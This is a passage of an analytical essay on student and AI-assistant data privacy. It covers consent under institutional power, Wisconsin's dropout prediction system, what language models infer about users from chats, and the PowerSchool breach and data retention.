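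An alternative can also be unusable for the person who needs it. The Icelandic authority accepted another university's monitoring, partly because students could sit the exam on campus instead. The student who complained couldn't, because his wife was a suspected Covid contact.

### Edmodo and the missing parents

Edmodo, the learning platform at Alliance's schools in Los Angeles, collected pupils' names, email addresses, birth dates and device identifiers. Hintze Law's *FTC Takes Action Against Education Technology Provider Edmodo* explains that under COPPA, a school can consent in parents' place or pass the company's request on to them. A school's own consent didn't cover Edmodo's use of the data for advertising. According to Willkie, the company showed advertisements to children under 13 and knowingly let outside advertisers collect identifiers such as the children's IP addresses.

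Whiteboard Advisors points out that Edmodo's terms made schools and teachers solely responsible for obtaining parents' consent. In a complaint filed in May 2023, the government alleged that Edmodo had failed to notify parents or get valid consent, and that it had kept children's information indefinitely until March 2020. Bernstein Shur puts the number of children affected in the hundreds of thousands. The FTC also called it an unfair practice to hand these duties to schools while giving them confusing and inaccurate information about consent. This was the first time the FTC had made that kind of allegation about a company's dealings with schools.

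Edmodo agreed to a $6 million penalty, which the FTC suspended because the company couldn't pay. Edmodo had stopped operating in the United States in September 2022. The case ended in a settlement, so no court tested the allegations. The order required Edmodo to delete any models it had built from data collected without proper authorisation, according to the FTC's guidance to other companies. The order also barred Edmodo from making pupils hand over more personal data than an online activity needed, which Security Magazine's *FTC orders Edmodo to stop using minor education data for advertising* (2023) describes as a first for an FTC order.

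The FTC examined who had to obtain consent and what it covered but, unlike the Swedish regulator, not whether a parent could realistically refuse. A mother whose child's teacher sets homework on Edmodo is probably no freer to refuse than the parents in Skellefteå, and American families often get no choice at all. Creel and Dixit (2022), in *Privacy and Paternalism*, cite a survey in which only 55 per cent of parents had received a disclosure about their school's software and 32 per cent said they couldn't opt out. The ban on demanding unnecessary data would help these families even if they signed everything the school sent home.

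### Microsoft and the Austrian school

In October 2025, Austria's data protection authority found that Microsoft had violated a pupil's right of access and used tracking cookies without consent. The pupil, represented by the Vienna privacy group noyb, had asked what data Microsoft 365 Education held about her. Microsoft referred the request to her school, which could supply only the little data it held itself because it couldn't see what Microsoft collected. The authority ordered Microsoft to provide the missing information, including how it used pupils' data for its own business purposes.

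Nobody in this arrangement could have told the pupil what she was agreeing to. Microsoft treated the school as the responsible party, much as Edmodo had in its terms, although the school had not written the software and had negotiated little about it. In a case about distance teaching, which *From data subjects to data suspects* also covers, the Greek authority went further and treated the education ministry as jointly responsible for data that a supplier collected for its own ends, because the ministry had created the conditions for collecting it.

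### The argument about dependence

The European decisions rest on an argument that can be put in four steps:

1. Consent justifies using a person's data only if the person could refuse without being worse off.
2. People who depend on an institution for something important can't refuse its requests without risking that.
3. So their consent doesn't justify what the institution does with their data.
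4. The institution needs another justification, and there must be limits that apply whether or not the person agrees.

Refusing consent can leave a student worse off in two ways. If she won't let a tutor see her marks, her tutoring will be less well aimed, which is a direct result of withholding them. If she loses a whole course because she won't submit to face recognition, she has been penalized, because nobody needs her face to teach her. Under the GDPR, it counts heavily against consent if a company or school makes a service conditional on data that the service doesn't need.

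The claim that people cannot freely consent to requests from an institution they depend on is too broad, since it would also rule out consent to school photographs. The Swedish authority used a narrower version, in which consent fails when the request concerns what the person depends on the institution for. Even that version is open to dispute, because Skellefteå offered the old method of taking attendance to anyone who refused. A critic could fairly ask what evidence would ever convince the authority that a pupil's consent was free.

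The claim is best defended as a presumption against schools when it is unclear whether consent was freely given. A pupil can't know whether refusing will affect how a teacher sees her, and a parent who agreed out of worry is unlikely to tell the school. The GDPR already requires organisations to prove that they have valid consent. The presumption does little harm when teachers can call the register instead, but it does more when the disputed system might help a pupil in trouble.

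The last step needs separate support, because treating consent as invalid removes the person's veto but doesn't by itself create good limits. If nobody else sets limits, the institution judges whether its own software is necessary, as the Dutch university largely did.

### Replies from learning analytics

Researchers in learning analytics have worried about the opposite danger, that consent will keep universities from helping the students who most need it. Part of the worry is that consent can skew the data. Suppose 200 of a university's 1,000 students will drop out. If 90 per cent of the students who will finish agree to share their data, but only 60 per cent of those who will drop out do, the university has data on 720 students who will finish and 120 who will drop out. The dropout rate in its data is 120/840, or about 14 per cent, while the true rate is 20 per cent. A model trained on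 this data would tend to underestimate risk, and the 80 future dropouts who declined would get no warning from it.

The numbers are invented, but willingness to consent does vary. In *Disparities in Students' Propensity to Consent to Learning Analytics*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2022) reported that it differed between demographic groups at an American university. Such differences can make a model less accurate for the groups that trust the institution least.

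Another reply is moral. Slade and Prinsloo (2013), in *Learning Analytics*, included among their principles that higher education must use data. In *An Elephant in the Learning Analytics Room* (2017), Prinsloo and Slade argued that a university that analyses its students' data becomes obliged to act on what it finds. On this view, a university that can see a student failing and does nothing has let her down, regardless of what she consented to at enrolment. Prinsloo and Slade also require the university to pay for effective support, which is a demanding condition. A university that buys a prediction system but hires no advisers has not met its obligation.

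Neither author thinks this settles the question of consent. Their earlier paper, *Student Privacy Self-Management* (2015), examined how three providers of online courses told users about tracking, and argued that a single choice between opting in and opting out is too crude. Rubel and Jones (2016), in *Student Privacy in Learning Analytics*, put more weight on autonomy. They wanted universities to justify each kind of data they collect, control who can see it, and account for which students benefit. Students should also know about the collection and have reasonable choices about it. Good average results don't show that the collection was fair to a student who got nothing from it.

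*A Data Protection Framework for Learning Analytics* (Cormack, 2016) largely addresses both concerns. It distinguishes finding patterns in student data from acting on a pattern for an individual student. The university could look for patterns without consent, under safeguards that protect students' interests, and would then ask each student whether she wanted help based on what it found. This avoids most of the bias, because the analysis includes everyone. It also means the student is asked for consent when she can understand the offer, instead of at enrolment three years earlier.

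The proposal doesn't remove the imbalance of power. A student may still hesitate to turn down help from the people who mark her work, and the university has analyzed her data before she has any say. A public university under the GDPR would also usually have to rely on its public task as the legal basis for the analysis. Still, the proposal is better than a consent form that students can't realistically refuse. It also shows that the statistical objection applies much more to research on the whole student body than to contacting one student.

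These replies are weaker when applied to assistants. A user who turns memory off mainly affects the answers she gets and doesn't distort predictions about anyone else, although her data may no longer help the company improve its product. An assistant company's duty to act is also less clear than that of a university, which has taken on responsibility for a student's education and employs people who can help. The company has a strong reason to respond when someone describes a crisis in a conversation, but that doesn't by itself justify keeping a lasting record of everything else the person has mentioned.

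### A pupil and an employee

A pupil using an assistant through a school account most closely resembles the pupils in the school cases. If teachers set work on the assistant, a pupil who refuses to use it misses the work, so a parent's signed consent form can't justify whatever the supplier wants to record. The school needs a legal basis in its task of teaching, and the supplier needs to limit itself to that task.

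An optional memory feature is a harder case. If the assistant works equally well for homework without it, and teachers can't see who has turned it on, then choosing it looks more like agreeing to a school photograph than to being recorded in the attendance register. That changes if the stored history feeds into marks, reports or a risk score. A school could therefore make consent to memory more meaningful by denying teachers access to the record, though it would still have to know what the supplier did with the data, which the Austrian school did not.

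The argument also applies to most employees with a company account. Hill Dickinson's *School fined over use of facial recognition* compares a school's power over pupils with an employer's power over staff. Sistema Ratio reports that the Italian authority has repeatedly rejected biometric time clocks, even when employees consented. An employee may earn a living from the job, and a manager who asks for consent also decides on pay and promotion.

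For ordinary work data, employers can often rely on a legal basis other than consent, such as the employment contract or a legitimate interest in running the business. These bases don't cover everything an assistant might remember. Someone who asks a company assistant to reschedule a meeting around chemotherapy has given it information that the employer may have no legitimate reason to keep. The risk is greater if administrators can read or export the conversations, and the employee may not know whether they can.

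### A teenager and an adult customer

The argument applies less well to a teenager with a personal account at home. She may badly want the assistant, and her friends may all use one, but she doesn't depend on the company for her marks, her education or a job. Her age is a stronger reason to doubt her consent, because at 14 she may not foresee how something she writes could affect her later.

Parental consent addresses that problem but creates another. Creel and Dixit contrast the view that adults must protect children with the view that children also need privacy to develop their own agency. Parents have far more power over a teenager than an assistant company does. If parents can inspect the assistant's memory, they may learn that their daughter has asked about her sexuality before she is ready to tell them. Limits on what the company may store and reuse would often protect teenagers at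 home better than more parental control.

An adult who buys an assistant for private use is free at the outset to refuse memory or choose another product. If she refuses memory and the assistant's answers become less personal, that is the ordinary result of withholding information, not a penalty. The argument about consent in schools therefore gives her no general reason to regard her own consent as invalid.

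Her position can change as the record grows. After two years, the assistant may know her projects, her family and the way she likes things explained, and leaving would mean building all that up again. This is the advantage that *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* warns about. Suppose the company now adds a condition she dislikes, for example that it may use her history for advertising. Let c be how much the condition costs her, in inconvenience or unease, and let L be the cost of leaving. If leaving is her only way to refuse, she will stay whenever

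c < L

When L is near zero, her staying is good evidence that she hardly minds. But if L is large, she may stay even though she minds a great deal, so the company can infer much less from the same agreement.

The argument therefore applies to her when a company ties her existing history to a new use that the assistant doesn't need, but not if she can refuse the new use and keep everything else. Under the eCampus decision, the company can't reply that she could switch to a competitor, because the European guidelines don't accept a rival's service as proof that consent was free. The guidelines were written for consent to additional uses of data, though, so they don't make every long-standing subscription suspect.

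European law makes it somewhat easier to leave an assistant by giving people a right to take the data they provided with them in a usable format. Regulators' guidance excludes data the company has inferred about them. A user could export what she told the assistant, but might have to leave behind what it inferred from her conversations, which may be part of what made it useful.

### Limits added in 2025 and 2026

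Several recent rules apply regardless of consent. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so it generally doesn't apply to an assistant that concludes from typed messages that a pupil is anxious, even though the resulting note may be just as revealing.

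Italian guidance similarly permits universities to supervise remote exams through video platforms, but they should use tools that don't collect irrelevant data such as location or biometrics, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Practice has been less consistent than the rulings. Two years after the Bocconi fine, the University of Milan's *Information on the Processing of Personal Data During Written Exams* (2023) still listed student consent as the basis for some monitored remote exams.

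In the United States, the FTC published an amended COPPA rule in April 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of it. Companies must now get separate consent from parents before they disclose a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC stated that disclosing data for advertising or to train AI is not integral, so a parent can accept an app without accepting those uses. The rule also adds biometric identifiers to the definition of personal information, requires a written retention policy and forbids companies from keeping children's data indefinitely.

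The requirement for separate consent covers disclosure to others, so it restricts an assistant company less when the company trains its own models on its users' conversations. The limits on retention still apply.

The FTC had also proposed writing schools' power to consent into the rule, with conditions on how companies could use the data. It left this out because the Department of Education was considering changes to FERPA. Schools and their suppliers still rely on the older guidance that applied to Edmodo.

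## Wisconsin's dropout predictions and the traits assistants infer

The rulings on consent mostly concern what schools may collect. Wisconsin's education department built its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) from records that schools already had to report. From 2012 to 2023, it used those records to infer something new about each pupil, which was how likely they were to finish high school on time. None of the pupils journalists interviewed in 2023 had known the system existed.

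### How the score worked

Twice a year, schools received a prediction for each pupil in grades six to nine (roughly ages 11 to 15). *Of Needles and Haystacks*, a post by the system's designer, Knowles, puts the total at more than 225,000 pupils. Scores ran from 0 to 100. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction explained that a score of 60 meant that 60 per cent of similar earlier pupils had graduated on time.

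The model used the previous year's attendance, suspensions, changes of school and state test results, along with the pupil's school and demographic details. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) counted more than 40 inputs, including race, gender and family income. Each year the department trained new models on five earlier cohorts whose outcomes it knew.

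Schools saw a coloured label beside each name. If s is the score and e its margin of error, the rules were:

- s + e < 78.5: high risk, in red
- s − e > 78.5: low risk, in green
- anything else: moderate risk, in yellow

The margin was about 3 points for nearly everyone, so a red label usually meant a score below 75.5. A pupil who scored 75 was labelled "high risk" even though, by the department's definition, three in four similar pupils had graduated on time. The department chose the 78.5 threshold to get a suitable number of pupils into each category, and schools could change it. About 11 per cent of pupils got a red label each year.

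Schools also received separate ratings for attendance, behaviour, mobility and test results. A pupil who had missed more than 20 days, for example, was rated high risk for attendance. A teacher could check the absences against the register and ask the family about them, which is harder to do with a probability computed from 40 inputs.

### Why most of the alarms were false

In March 2021 the department compared its predictions with the outcomes. Of the pupils it had expected to graduate on time, 97 per cent did, as did 74 per cent of those it had expected not to. Todd Feathers reported these figures in *False Alarm* (2023), an investigation for the American news organisation The Markup.

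Suppose a district has 1,000 pupils, and the system flags 150 of them. At those rates, the results would be:

| | Graduated on time | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 111 | 39 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 825 | 25 | 850 |
| All pupils | 936 | 64 | 1,000 |

Most of the flags are wrong, but a flagged pupil has a 26 per cent chance of not graduating on time, against 3 per cent for the rest. The flags pick out 39 of the 64 pupils who needed help. The district could cut the false alarms by flagging only the 50 pupils with the lowest scores. If 25 of those failed to graduate on time, only half the flags would be wrong, but the district would miss 39 pupils who needed help instead of 25.

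Knowles presented this trade-off as the central design problem and wrote that many earlier systems had handled it badly. In PBS Wisconsin's *Todd Feathers on the Wisconsin Dropout Early Warning System* (2023), Feathers said the department chose to accept more false alarms to catch the pupils who would drop out.

That is a good choice if a false alarm leads to something minor, such as a short, unneeded talk with a counsellor, but a worse one if the label changes how adults treat the pupil. Middle schools in Racine once used DEWS's graduation forecasts to help pick pupils for a "Violence Free Zone" programme, which included sending disruptive pupils to a separate classroom, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*.

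The department told PBS Wisconsin that people were right to worry about how labels affect pupils, but said the label was there to get pupils help. "I wish we didn't need a label to open those doors," its spokesperson said. When The Markup asked whether the system was racist, the department replied that the mathematics reflected a racist society and that the department needed such tools to make education fairer. It also said The Markup had fundamentally misunderstood the system, but did not say how.

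### Black and Hispanic pupils

The 2021 analysis found that the false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black pupils than for White pupils, and 18 points higher for Hispanic pupils. "False alarm rate" can mean either the share of flagged pupils who graduate or the share of graduates who had been flagged. The Markup understood it in the first sense, as showing that flags were wrong more often for Black pupils. But Perdomo and colleagues found that, at any given score, non-White pupils graduated less often than White pupils, which makes the second sense more likely.

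The two measures can point in opposite directions. The Markup reports on-time graduation rates of 94 per cent for White pupils and 71 per cent for Black pupils. Take 1,000 of each and, using invented numbers of flags, suppose the system flags 80 White pupils, of whom 50 graduate, and 500 Black pupils, of whom 270 graduate. The flag is then wrong for 62 per cent of the flagged White pupils and 54 per cent of the flagged Black pupils. Yet 38 per cent of the Black graduates were flagged (270 of 710), against 5 per cent of the White graduates (50 of 940). A gap of this kind would mean that many Black pupils who were going to graduate anyway spent years with a warning beside their names.

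The scores could also disadvantage Black pupils who did need help. Among pupils whose real chance of graduating on time was 80 per cent, White pupils scored around 35 and non-White pupils around 60. A school that started with the lowest scores would reach the White pupils first, though both groups were equally at risk. Perdomo and colleagues could not tell whether this had widened the gap in graduation rates.

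Kristin Woelfel, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told The Markup that under American civil rights law a government's use of race must be "narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest. Preventing dropouts could be such an interest, but the argument for using race is much weaker if the system didn't prevent any.

### Whether the label helped

Comparing all the red-labelled pupils with everyone else can't settle this, because the red-labelled pupils were at greater risk to begin with. Perdomo and colleagues instead compared pupils just on either side of the threshold. A pupil whose upper score (s + e) was 78.4 and one whose upper score was 78.6 were practically alike, but one had a red label and the other a yellow one. If Y is 1 for a pupil who graduates on time and 0 otherwise, the effect of the red label is

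τ = E[Y(red) − Y(yellow) | s + e = 78.5]

If the label works, a pupil predicted to drop out gets help and graduates, so the prediction turns out to be wrong. Based on 1,888 pupils within a point of the threshold, the label was estimated to raise the graduation rate by 4.8 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2 to 11.6. The Markup, which had seen an early version of the research, reported that DEWS had no effect on graduation. The finished paper supports a weaker statement, that the label may have helped but the data are also consistent with no effect. Five points would be a large benefit, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The method measures the effect only near the threshold, so it reveals little about the effect on a pupil with a score of 30.

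Evidence from elsewhere is no more encouraging. In a randomised trial across 73 schools in three Midwestern states, early warning systems slightly reduced chronic absence after a year but had no measurable effect on suspensions or low grades.

*On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) explains that a good forecast may change nothing because somebody has to act on it, for example by providing a tutor. In 2011, Wisconsin's education department asked for $20 million to send to struggling districts. The governor instead cut state school funding by nearly $800 million, and the department began piloting DEWS the next year. One superintendent told The Markup, "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out.'"

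Clune and Knowles (2016), one of whom designed the system, acknowledged in *Delivery of State-provided Predictive Analytics to Schools* that the scores were only weakly linked to any intervention, and that the state could do little to make schools act beyond supplying data and training. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), no one systematically recorded what schools did in response. Without those records, nobody can tell whether students received help that didn't work or received no help at all.

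Perdomo and colleagues also question whether the state needed individual scores. Five schools accounted for 10 per cent of Wisconsin's dropouts, and among pupils in similar schools and districts, individual details such as test scores added little to the prediction. They argue that sending help to whole schools would therefore have worked about as well, provided the help works equally well for any pupil who isn't already very likely to graduate. But a programme for pupils who can't read well would still have to find them. The researchers also warn against applying the result to places as different from Wisconsin as New York City. Data minimisation would require the individual scores to be necessary, and in Wisconsin this result makes that hard to defend. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), Mia Townsend, a former pupil from the north side of Milwaukee, similarly suggested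 that the state use the predictions to improve schools in "higher-risk" areas instead of labelling children.

The department withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023. It told district administrators in a letter that it was pausing the system to explore tools that met schools' current needs.

### What models can tell from a conversation

DEWS needed a state's worth of school records, but a language model can infer personal attributes from ordinary writing. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab and colleagues (2024) asked models to guess attributes such as location, income and sex from the posts of 520 Reddit users. The best model's first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time. One clue to location was a complaint about waiting to make a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre associated with Melbourne.

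Personality is harder to infer. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), people talked to a chatbot and filled in a personality questionnaire. When the chatbot had instructions to assess their personality, its estimates correlated with their answers at 0.44 on average. Without those instructions the average was about 0.25, which accounts for only 6 per cent of the variation between people.

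Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, used 62,090 real chats from 668 ChatGPT users. They trained a small language model to sort people into three levels of each trait. The model often did better than chance. It did best on extraversion in chats about relationships and personal reflection, where its accuracy was 44 per cent above the baseline in relative terms. If the baseline were one in three, accuracy would be 48 per cent, so the model would still be wrong about half the time. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reported accuracy of up to 60 per cent for agreeableness and emotional stability.

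For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people stated their age, gender, religion or similar facts, then had a model infer age group, gender and country from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. It could infer most of what it could about country and gender from the first 5 per cent of a history.

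The averages were respectable, but as in Wisconsin, the errors fell heavily on particular groups. The model mistook half the women for men and about half the Pakistanis for citizens of other countries, often the United States or Britain. It did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. Its explanations relied on stereotypes, for example that people who ask technical questions are male and that people who write fluent English are American. A wrong guess might protect the privacy of a Nigerian woman who writes software, but she could also get answers meant for somebody else.

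These studies test what models can infer when researchers ask them to. There is less evidence about what products do. In *Big Help or Big Brother?*, an audit presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Vekaria, Canino and colleagues examined nine AI assistants that run as browser extensions. Several inferred traits such as age, gender, income and interests, and used them to personalize answers as the user moved between websites. The assistants often sent the full content of a page to their makers' servers, and some did so with health records. A browser assistant can therefore infer a person's traits from pages they have only read.

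### Which inferences people accept

People mind assistants inferring their traits less than one might expect, at least when they can see the inferences. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that drew inferences from the ChatGPT histories of 18 regular users and showed them the messages behind each one. The participants rated 215 inferences, and their average comfort was 4 out of 5. They described the experience as interesting more often than upsetting, and one compared it to reading a journal.

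Still, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. People were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them, which had an average comfort rating of 1.7, than with intrusive ones they expected, which averaged 3.2. Participants considered 166 inferences accurate, but they saw no use in the system having 23 of them. Other inferences were wrong, often because the tool had misinterpreted why something was in the chat. For example, one participant pasted in a job advertisement, and the tool treated a detail in it as a fact about the participant.

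Participants' comfort depended most on who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 when the assistant's maker used the inference to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when outside tools used it to act on the person's behalf. The participants were Americans familiar with AI, and they were judging a research tool's guesses instead of ChatGPT's own, so the exact figures shouldn't carry much weight. But their objections are close to those that contextual integrity describes. People had shared something for a purpose, and they objected when it became a lasting claim about them or went to someone they hadn't dealt with.

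### A red label and a changed answer

In Wisconsin, an adult who saw a pupil's red label might never have met the pupil. Feathers pointed out that the label could be the first thing a teacher learned about a new ninth-grader, and pupils feared it would confirm teachers' existing prejudices. But a teacher can also get to know the pupil and stop believing the label. The department told schools to treat the score as a starting point for inquiry.

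Usually no human reads the traits an assistant infers, so they don't cause that sort of stigma, but they do affect the answers the user gets. Suppose a student asks which mathematics course to take, and the assistant has inferred from earlier chats that she lacks confidence. It recommends the easier course in a kind and reasonable tone, and she can't tell that a more confident student would have got different advice. One of Monteiro's participants thought personalized advertisements less creepy than an assistant "changing how it talks to you", because the advertisements were at least visible.

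Current models adapt unevenly to users' personalities. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), a system that had to infer a user's personality from the conversation adapted about 40 per cent as much as it did when told the trait directly. It adapted readily to extraverted or anxious users but hardly at all to introverted or calm ones, even when told the trait. AI models scored the adaptation, and their scores differed on how much a system adapted but matched on which traits it adapted to most.

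A stored inference can at least appear on a settings page, where the user may find it and object. Zaman and Hoque (2026) found in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* that ChatGPT's memory tends to turn passing symptoms into lasting diagnoses, but users can read such an entry. A model can also make a new inference while it writes an answer and leave no record of it.

Assistants are harder to evaluate from outside than DEWS was. Wisconsin kept its labels, which could be checked four years later against who had graduated. Journalists could obtain the department's analysis, and the arbitrary threshold gave researchers a natural experiment. An assistant company could run a better experiment by switching off an inference for a random group of users and comparing the results. Outsiders can't do that, and even the company would have trouble deciding what counts as success, because good advice has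 no clear outcome like graduation.

### A right to reasonable inferences

The law has mostly concentrated on the data that goes into a profile. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), argued that European law gives people much weaker protection against what organisations conclude about them. They proposed a new right covering high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage reputation, or that are hard to verify and feed into important decisions. Before drawing one, an organisation would have to show:

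1. why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference;
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision in question;
3. that the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

The person could then challenge an inference that seemed unreasonable.

DEWS would have struggled to meet the first requirement because it used race. It might have met the third, since it ranked pupils by risk fairly well. Whether it met the second depends on how strictly one reads "relevant". A dropout score is relevant to preventing dropouts, but if relevance only means being on the same subject, the right would permit an accurate score that helps nobody. Wisconsin's experience suggests adding a requirement to state what action will follow from the inference and to check whether that action works.

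Legal scholars have raised other difficulties. Dara Hallinan and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2020 that the GDPR's accuracy principle already applies to opinions about people, which would make part of the new right unnecessary. Alicia Solow-Niederman, in *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* (2022), criticised privacy law's reliance on individual control, because companies use data from some people to draw conclusions about others. A pupil in Wisconsin could have challenged her own score, but she had no say over the records of older pupils that it came from. Companies may also resist explaining their methods by calling them trade secrets.

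European courts have moved partway toward Wachter and Mittelstadt's position. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR if lenders rely heavily on the score. The same reasoning could apply to a dropout score that schools followed closely. It would rarely apply to an assistant's guess about someone's confidence, because the rule covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

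An assistant may also draw dozens of small inferences in one conversation, too many for any company to justify each in advance. The right would be workable if it covered only inferences that are stored, concern sensitive subjects, or are shared with anyone else. For the rest, showing people the evidence would serve some of the same purpose. Monteiro's participants used the linked messages to decide whether an inference was wrong, or correct but private.

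### Guessing a user's age

Some inferences are meant to protect the user. In January 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a system that estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18, using signals such as how long the account has existed and the times of day the user is active. If the system classifies a user as probably under 18, ChatGPT limits material such as graphic violence and sexual role-play. Asking users their age is less intrusive, but a 14-year-old can lie about it.

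The arithmetic is the same as in Wisconsin. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are under 18, and the system correctly flags 90 of them but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the adults. It will restrict 90 minors and 90 adults, so half of its flags will be wrong. To miss fewer teenagers, a company will have to restrict more adults. Zaman and Garimella's results give reason for caution about accuracy, because their model inferred age less accurately than any other trait and tended to treat contemporary interests as a sign of youth. But their participants were all adults, and the model had only the text of their messages, so the study doesn't measure how well OpenAI's system separates 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds.

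Flagging many people, some of them wrongly, is easier to defend here than it was in Wisconsin, because the flag leads to a definite action whether or not a busy counsellor reads a dashboard. The harm from a mistake is also clearer. An adult mistaken for a teenager loses access to some material until the mistake is corrected. To get the restrictions lifted, they have to provide more personal data, proving their age to an outside verification company with a selfie or an identity document.

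## PowerSchool and the Los Angeles school chatbot: how much data was kept and shared

Storing student records can do harm in itself, because a thief can take whatever a school or its supplier still holds. In December 2024 a hacker copied millions of pupils' records from PowerSchool, an American vendor of student information systems. Some of the records went back decades. Earlier that year the Los Angeles Unified School District had launched a chatbot called Ed and shut it down within months. A former employee of the company that built Ed alleged that the software sent pupils' personal details along with questions that didn't need them.

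### How the hacker got in

The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Privacy Complaint Report* (2025) describes the PowerSchool attack in detail, based on the experience of 20 school boards and the provincial education ministry. The hacker used the login of a subcontractor who did technical support for PowerSchool from outside the United States. The experts PowerSchool hired could not determine how the hacker got the login.

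The login opened PowerSource, PowerSchool's customer support portal. The portal did not require PowerSchool's own staff to use multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity on top of a password, such as a code sent to a phone. PowerSchool said the portal was old and had not been built to support it. From the portal, a support worker with enough privileges could enter a school board's student information system to do maintenance, if the board had given permission. Permission was off by default, but boards could switch it on for certain dates or leave it "always on", and many left it on.

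The hacker could get into any system where that permission was active, including those that boards ran on their own servers. Some districts had wanted to host inBloom's software themselves to keep control of their data. Local storage would not have protected them from this attack, because the supplier could still reach the data from outside.

Between 19 and 28 December, the hacker used a script to copy two tables, one about students and one about teachers. PowerSchool found out on 28 December, when it received a ransom demand. Somebody had used the same login in August and September, but PowerSchool no longer had the activity logs that could have shown whether that person reached pupils' data. Canadian government guidance recommends keeping security logs for at least six months, and critical ones for 13. PowerSchool should have kept its logs for longer, even though many of its customers were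 keeping pupils' records for far too long. Data minimisation supports deleting those records sooner, and it also allows keeping logs for months because they are needed to catch intruders.

### What the hacker took

The student table varied from board to board. In Ontario it could include a pupil's address, date of birth, health card number, medical conditions, Indigenous status, disciplinary notes, and locker combination. It also held parents' names and contact details. According to *Investigation into the PowerSchool Breach* (2025), by the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, PowerSchool told the office that the theft was narrower than Alberta schools had reported and that the medical information consisted of "limited medical alert notes".

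The student records stolen from the Toronto board went back to September 1985, and those from neighbouring Peel went back to 1965. A five-year-old who started school in Peel that year would have been about 64 when the hacker copied the records. One small Catholic board in northeastern Ontario had no records stolen from before 2020. These dates give the oldest record at each board, so they don't show how many old records there were.

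The attack affected about 3.86 million people in Ontario and 5.2 million across Canada, as CP24 (2025) reported from the Ontario findings. More than 700,000 of them were in Alberta. CJME reported more than 285,000 in Newfoundland and Labrador, where every school uses PowerSchool.

The most quoted worldwide figure, 60 million students and 10 million teachers, comes from American prosecutors, who described it as the number of people whose data the hacker had threatened to leak. At the time, PowerSchool advertised that it served more than 60 million students worldwide. The true total could be lower, because some customers lost no data, or higher, because others lost the records of former students as well as current ones. The Ontario report says the attack reached schools throughout the United States but gives no separate American total.

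### A ransom and a second demand

The hacker, a 19-year-old Massachusetts student named Matthew Lane, demanded 30 bitcoin, then worth about $2.85 million. PowerSchool paid a ransom. On 4 May 2025, the Toronto and Peel boards and others received a new demand over the same data. PowerSchool told the Ontario commissioner that a rogue member of the hacking group had sent it. The company also said it had seen a video of the data being deleted.

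Lane pleaded guilty, and in October 2025 a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. By November, nobody had found the data published or for sale on the dark web. The Ontario report still advises schools to assume that a thief is using stolen data or may do so later, whatever the thief has promised. A video of someone destroying one copy doesn't prove that no other copy exists, so schools can protect people reliably only by deleting records before anyone steals them.

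### What deletion could have prevented

Some of the stolen information should never have been in the system. When the investigator asked Ontario school boards about collecting health card, social insurance and insurance policy numbers, most admitted that they'd had no authority to do so. One had included an optional field for the health card number on its registration form, in case of a medical emergency at school. In Newfoundland and Labrador, the hacker took the health numbers of 244,917 current and former students. The province's education department had no legal authority to collect or keep those numbers, according to the privacy commissioner's *Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner releases Report P-2026-001* (2026).

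Many Ontario boards readily acknowledged that some of the information they held about a student no longer served a purpose after the student left. Alberta requires boards to keep a student's record for seven years after the student leaves and lets them vote to keep it longer.

A simple model shows how much such a rule can do. Let a be the number of pupils who join a board each year, T the number of years they stay, and R the number of years for which the board keeps their records afterwards. Once the numbers have settled, the database holds

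N = a(T + R)

people. With 1,000 new pupils a year and 13 years of schooling, a board that had deleted nothing since 1985 would have held about 52,000 records by the time of the attack. If it had deleted each record seven years after the pupil left, it would have held 20,000. The rule would have protected 32,000 former pupils. It would have done nothing for the 13,000 children still at school, whose addresses and medical details were the most current, or for the 7,000 who had left recently.

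Those 20,000 people depended on access control. If p is the probability that someone steals the records in a given year, the expected number of people exposed that year is p × a(T + R). Deletion lowers R, and better access control lowers p. The table lists what each measure would probably have protected in this attack.

| Measure | What it would probably have protected |
|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication on the support portal | Everything |
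| Maintenance access only during repairs | Everything, at boards with no repair under way |
| Deleting records on a schedule | Records of people who had left long before |
| Not collecting health card and social insurance numbers | Those numbers, for current and former pupils |
| Erasing the data of former customers | Everything those customers had stored |

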